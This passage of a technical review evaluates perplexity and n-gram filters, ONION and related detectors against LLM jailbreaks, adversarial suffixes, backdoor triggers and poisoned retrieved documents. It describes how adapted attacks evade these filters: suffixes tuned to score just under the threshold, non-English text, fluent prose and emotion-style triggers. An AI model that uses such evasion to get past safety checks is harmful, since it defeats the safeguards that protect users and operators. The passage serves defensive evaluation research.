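In most of the tests so far, the attacks came from programs that were not designed to evade the detector. A real attacker may know or guess that a system has a perplexity filter, and can then look for text that passes it. The results of those tests are a poor guide to how well a detector will work against such an attacker.

### What a fair test needs

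A fair test needs an attacker who knows the detector, because testing only with attacks that ignore it can make it look more effective than it is. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) ran an automated attack called PRS on ten models. It succeeded on 89% of harmful requests on average with no filter, and on none with their own filter in place. When they adapted the attack to the filter, it succeeded on 82%.

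Testing a detector with a weakly adapted attack can mislead almost as much as not adapting the attack at all, and people who test their own detector have little reason to keep improving an attack once it fails. Boreiko and colleagues found that their first adapted versions of PRS were less successful than the one they settled on after talking to the attack's designers. They also argue that when Jain and colleagues tried to adapt GCG to a perplexity filter, the low success rates created a false sense of security.

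The legitimate prompts should match the attacks in perplexity and length. Otherwise the detector may score well by picking up a difference unrelated to tampering. For example, if every attack in a test is a 20-token request with a 20-token suffix, and nine in ten legitimate prompts are shorter than 40 tokens, a program that flags anything of 40 tokens or more catches every attack with a false positive rate of 10%. Matching perplexity is just as important. Whole-prompt filters that had caught nearly every GCG suffix did no better than chance on the matched prompts that Alshaalan and Rodrigues used to test CPD Online. But a matched set is deliberately harder than real traffic, so the tester also needs an unselected sample of the system's own inputs to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

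The tester should fix the false positive rate before looking at the attacks. On Llama 2 7B, the adapted PRS attack succeeded on 62% of requests when the filter rejected 0.1% of natural text, but rarely on more than 25% when the filter rejected 5%. Someone who chooses the threshold afterwards can quote a low false positive rate from one threshold and a low attack success rate from another, although no single threshold achieves both.

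Finally, the test should count the attacks that pass the filter and work. Suppose an attacker generates 100 texts, 90 of which are too garbled to work, and the filter flags only those 90. Its detection rate is 90%, but it has blocked no attack that would have worked. The share of attacks that pass can also make a filter look worse than it is. Boreiko and colleagues' filter stopped almost none of the texts from PAIR, an attack that writes fluent prose, but PAIR succeeded on only 13% of requests even without a filter.

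The count should also include every attempt on each request, because the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing the filter and working, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Another LLM usually judges whether an attack worked. A judge that misses harmful answers makes any defence look better. Boreiko and colleagues compared six judging set-ups with human labels on 2,000 answers. The judge in their main experiments missed 18% of the harmful answers, and the first version of LLaMA Guard missed 52%.

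### A filter built from token counts

The filter in these experiments uses an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it by counting how often such sequences occur in a corpus. Boreiko and colleagues set n to 2, so the model looks at only one preceding token. Their corpus has a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and code. The probability that token w follows token v is

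P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v),

where C(v, w) is the number of times w comes directly after v, and C(v) is the number of times v occurs. They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the corpus gets a very small probability instead of zero.

The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs of neighbouring tokens, and its perplexity is

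(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

The filter rejects the prompt if any window reaches 38,276.

Suppose six pairs in a window have a probability of 0.01 each, and the seventh never occurs in the corpus. If the seventh pair's first token occurs about a million times, the pair's probability is about one in a million and the window's perplexity is 373. Two such pairs raise the perplexity to about 1,400, and four raise it to about 19,000. The window exceeds the threshold only when it has five, so at this threshold the filter is suited to detecting long runs of strange text. An inserted trigger such as "cf" creates two odd pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so it would probably pass.

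Boreiko and colleagues scored ten million windows of natural text that they had kept out of the counts, and set the threshold so that 99.9% of them scored below it. About 99.9% of whole prompts in a separate collection of instructions also passed. The prompts averaged about 30 tokens, or 23 overlapping windows, so about 2.3% would have failed if each window independently had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. Fewer failed because overlapping windows tend to exceed it together, and probably also because short instructions are plainer than a corpus that includes code. Long documents may pass less often.

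They used 95 GCG suffixes to help choose the window size. In two sets of results, at the same 99.9% pass rate for natural text, windows of two tokens let through 42% to 54% of the suffixes, windows of four let through 7% to 16%, and windows of eight let through none. Counting sequences longer than pairs did not help, because most long sequences, including many from ordinary text, never occur even in a very large corpus.

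The filter has practical advantages over a language model. It needs only a table of counts, not a graphics processor, and its threshold doesn't change when the company updates the protected model. An operator can also look up which pairs caused an alarm. In the original PRS attack on Llama 2 7B, 53% of the token pairs never occur in the corpus.

Its main weakness is other languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests and measured how many the filter rejected.

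| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Czech | 51.7% | English | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| German | 29.0% | Korean, Chinese | 0% |

They call these rates relatively low for most languages with simple word forms, but a filter that rejects more than a third of French messages would be unusable for a public service. The requests tested were harmful, but the filter does not measure harm, so it would probably reject legitimate messages in these languages about as often. The very low rates for Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese may also be a problem. The Llama 2 tokeniser splits much of this text into single characters or parts of characters. If their sequences are easy to predict, the filter might also pass strange text in those scripts.

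### How well attacks did under the filter

The next table gives the average success rate of five attacks on the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The 1% for GCG is the average of the results for the ten models. The paper prints 0.09, which is their sum.)

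The filter stops almost all of the original PRS and GCG attacks, whose text is very strange, but makes little difference to the other three, which already take fluency into account. The adapted attacks are a better measure of the filter's protection. The filter lowers the success rate of adapted PRS by seven percentage points and of adapted GCG by four. The benefit also depends on the model. The success rate of PRS fell from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

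An attack passes if its score stays below the threshold, even if it doesn't read naturally. The adapted PRS suffixes for Llama 2 7B had a median score of 36,045, just under the threshold of 38,276, compared with about 12 million for the original suffixes. The adapted suffixes were still very unlikely under Llama 2, with a median perplexity of 56,338 in windows of eight tokens. Even after adaptation, PRS and GCG were more successful than the three attacks designed for fluency from the start.

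These near-misses suggest that a stricter threshold would stop more attacks, and the fall to about 25% at a 5% rejection rate confirms this for one model. A 5% rate might be acceptable if flagged prompts go on to a slower classifier, but probably not if the system refuses them. The rates for other languages would be higher.

### What a fluency requirement costs the attacker

A limit on perplexity rules out most of the texts an attacker could use. If a text of n tokens has a perplexity of at most P, the language model gives it a probability of at least 1/Pⁿ. The probabilities of all n-token texts add up to one, so at most Pⁿ of them can meet the limit. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹¹³ possible suffixes of 25 tokens. At most 50²⁵ of them, or about 3 × 10⁴², can have a perplexity of 50 or less, which is about one in 10⁷⁰.

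The filter may still leave an enormous number of texts, and the calculation doesn't establish whether any of them would work as an attack. The calculation also gives no guarantee at a loose threshold. The limit of 38,276 is larger than the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so Pⁿ is larger than the number of possible texts. In practice, the filter still rejects a lot of strange text because token pairs vary so much in frequency.

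Boreiko and colleagues measured the extra computation on the first 50 requests, with Llama 2 7B as the target. They compared their filter with one that uses Llama 2's own perplexity over windows of text, and set both to pass 99.9% of ordinary instructions.

| Filter | Success of PRS | Median number of operations | Relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.42 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Token-pair counts | 62% | 5.17 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 |
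| Windowed perplexity under Llama 2 | 62% | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 |

All the texts adapted to the windowed Llama 2 filter also passed a filter on whole-prompt perplexity. With only 50 requests, the 62% figure is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so one of the filters may be somewhat better than the other. But there is no sign that the language model gave much more protection, even though it uses far more context than one preceding token.

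Filtering did increase the computation the attack needed. On a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, the median attack would take about six minutes without a filter, nine with the count-based filter and 39 with the Llama 2 filter. Boreiko and colleagues regard the increase from the Llama 2 filter as security by obscurity. A tester who stops after a fixed amount of computation records a failure and concludes that the model is robust, although a longer search would have succeeded.

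Making attacks take more computation can still help a defender. Someone who needs 1,000 different attack texts would use about 650 hours of processor time instead of 95. However, each text needs to be generated only once. Boreiko and colleagues note that their measure would count no computation for an attacker who copies a finished text from the internet, though they expect such texts to stop working as developers update their models.

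### Text that is both probable and harmful

Requiring fluent text does not hinder an attacker whose text was ordinary from the start. The token-pair filter rejected only one of the 300 harmful requests in English. The other 299 are plain sentences, which a model refuses because of its safety training. "Send the completed report to the address below" is an attack or a legitimate command depending on what the user asked for. Any score based only on the text is the same in both cases, so no threshold can separate them, even with a perfect model of language.

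In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues audited six defences that work on a model's input, using 100 natural-language jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. One of the defences, a perplexity detector, raised no alarm on any of the 3,000 records produced by combining the 100 prompts with six models and five thresholds. Of those records, 346 were successful jailbreaks.

The 346 successes are therefore not all different attacks. Dividing by five, the number of thresholds, gives about 69 successes among 600 pairs of prompt and model. Granite 4.1 accounts for 52 of them and Phi-4 for 11. The thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 are presumably ratios to some baseline, since nearly all text has a perplexity above 10.

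The success rates also contain some noise. Without any defence, Google's Gemma 4 refused all 100 prompts, but 5% of attacks on it succeeded in the perplexity test. The difference probably comes from random variation in the answers or from the judge, because a filter that only scores a prompt and raises no alarm can't change the model's answer. Pratap and colleagues nevertheless list this among the cases where a defence made a model less safe. They also report that a separate check on token ratios filtered 803 records with perplexity scores below the threshold, so the result of zero applies only to the perplexity score.

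They conclude that no threshold could detect these attacks without discarding most legitimate traffic. They may well be right, but they did not measure false alarms on legitimate prompts, so the audit shows only that the filter was useless at the five settings they tried. The attack prompts averaged about 400 tokens, and NVIDIA's check for long, fluent text, which was not one of the six defences, might have flagged some of them.

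The attackers in this audit did not know about the filter, and nobody had adjusted the prompts to evade it. This makes the negative result stronger evidence, because a filter that misses prompts anyone can copy from a forum does not need to be tested against a more capable attacker. That second test would have been necessary if the filter had done well.

Two other parts of the audit are relevant to methods that look for an inserted span or a lasting change. One defence deletes the end of a prompt and checks what remains with a safety filter. Attack success was 13.16% whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens. The filter also gave the same verdict on every shortened version of a given prompt. This supports the view that such a prompt has no separate part that a system could cut out.

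The other defence monitors a conversation in which the attacker spreads a request over four turns. Pratap and colleagues built it with CUSUM, the accumulation rule that CPD Online uses, but applied the rule to an estimate of each turn's harmfulness instead of entropy. It raised an alarm in 12.1% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and in 15.1% of the 3,474 others. They call the alarms in the second group false positives, but those conversations appear to be failed attacks, and a warning about a failed attack is not a mistake. The alarms did not predict which attacks would succeed, because the individual turns were too innocuous to give CUSUM even a weak signal to accumulate.

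### Retrieved documents

Attack documents that a system retrieves may have lower perplexity than legitimate ones. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (April 2026), perplexity under Llama-2-7B separated the two with an AUROC of 0.548 on general-knowledge questions, 0.760 on questions that require several facts, and 0.197 on financial questions.

The value of 0.548 is close to chance. With the value of 0.760, if both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of legitimate documents would catch only about 9% of the attacks, and one that flags 5% would catch about 26%. This fits the paper's remark that practical thresholds cause many false alarms on that set.

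On the financial questions, where the attack texts were usually more fluent than the legitimate ones, flagging documents with *low* perplexity would raise the AUROC from 0.197 to 0.803. Under the same assumption about the curves, a reversed threshold that caught half of the attacks would flag about 11% of legitimate documents, and one that caught 90% would flag about 53%. But the reversed rule would do worse than chance on the other two sets, with AUROCs of 0.452 and 0.240, so a builder would have to know in advance which kind of collection an attacker would choose.

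### A retest of ONION

Detectors that work word by word can fail when an attack contains no odd words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, tested ONION, one such detector, on Llama 2 7B with its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. ONION lowered the success rate of an attack with inserted trigger words from 90–98% to 12–49%, but an attack triggered by the emotional style of the whole message still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

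As with a natural trigger sentence, a message in a consistent style contains no single word whose deletion makes much difference. ONION may also work less well against other inserted-word attacks than it did against this one, which needs two trigger words to appear together, so removing either word stops it. On news articles, the attack's success rate fell from 96.7% to 25.75%. To achieve that, ONION would have needed to remove each trigger only about 48% of the time, if it caught them independently. The same detection rate would give much less protection against an attack that needs only one of several triggers.

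A builder might respond by looking for unusual style instead of unusual words. Liu and colleagues warn that this could penalise people who write expressively. A complaints service, for example, regularly receives messages from angry customers who have good reason to write emotionally.

### Which scores have faced which attacks

No published work seems to test a co-occurrence score against an attacker who knows about it. The evaluation of CoCoTen used only existing prompts. The nearest evidence comes from the token-pair filter. A token's surprisal given its neighbour is its surprisal alone minus their PMI, so a token passes the filter more easily if it is common and has a high PMI with the preceding token. The adapted PRS attack still succeeded on 82% of requests against this filter, which is a bad sign for co-occurrence scores. But the filter checks only adjacent tokens, whereas the speech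 recognition methods compared words across a whole passage. PRS also adds a long suffix instead of replacing one word. An attacker who wants to substitute a single word has far fewer options, so a co-occurrence score might work better against that kind of attack.

The table lists the five kinds of target against the main families of score. "None known" means there seems to be no published test, so the score might work or fail. The last row covers attackers who know about the detector.

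| Target | Co-occurrence | Scores for single words | Perplexity of prompts or windows | Token labels and accumulated entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted word | Tested on emails: PMI alone caught 54% at a 23% false positive rate | Tested on classifiers: FGWS caught 57% to 92% | Example sentences only: a typing error scored higher than a reversed meaning | None known |
| Trigger | None known | ONION caught many rare words but missed fluent sentences and style; UNMASK caught 99% of inserted triggers | None known | None known |
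| Adversarial suffix | None known | None known | Caught nearly all original GCG suffixes on short requests; weak on readable suffixes | Located GCG suffixes well; F1 of 0.77 to 0.85 on a set of mostly readable suffixes |
| Text planted in retrieved material | None known | None known | In emails, caught 69% to 75% of random-looking attacks and no fluent ones; AUROC of 0.20 to 0.76 on documents | None known |
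| Request in natural prose | CoCoTen had an F1 of 0.69 to 0.91 after training on labelled jailbreaks | None known | No alarms in 3,000 records | None known |
| Any target, attacker knows the detector | None known | Early tests of FGWS and UNMASK: evasion made the attacks much weaker | Strongest suffix attack succeeded on 82% of requests, against 89% with no filter | None known |
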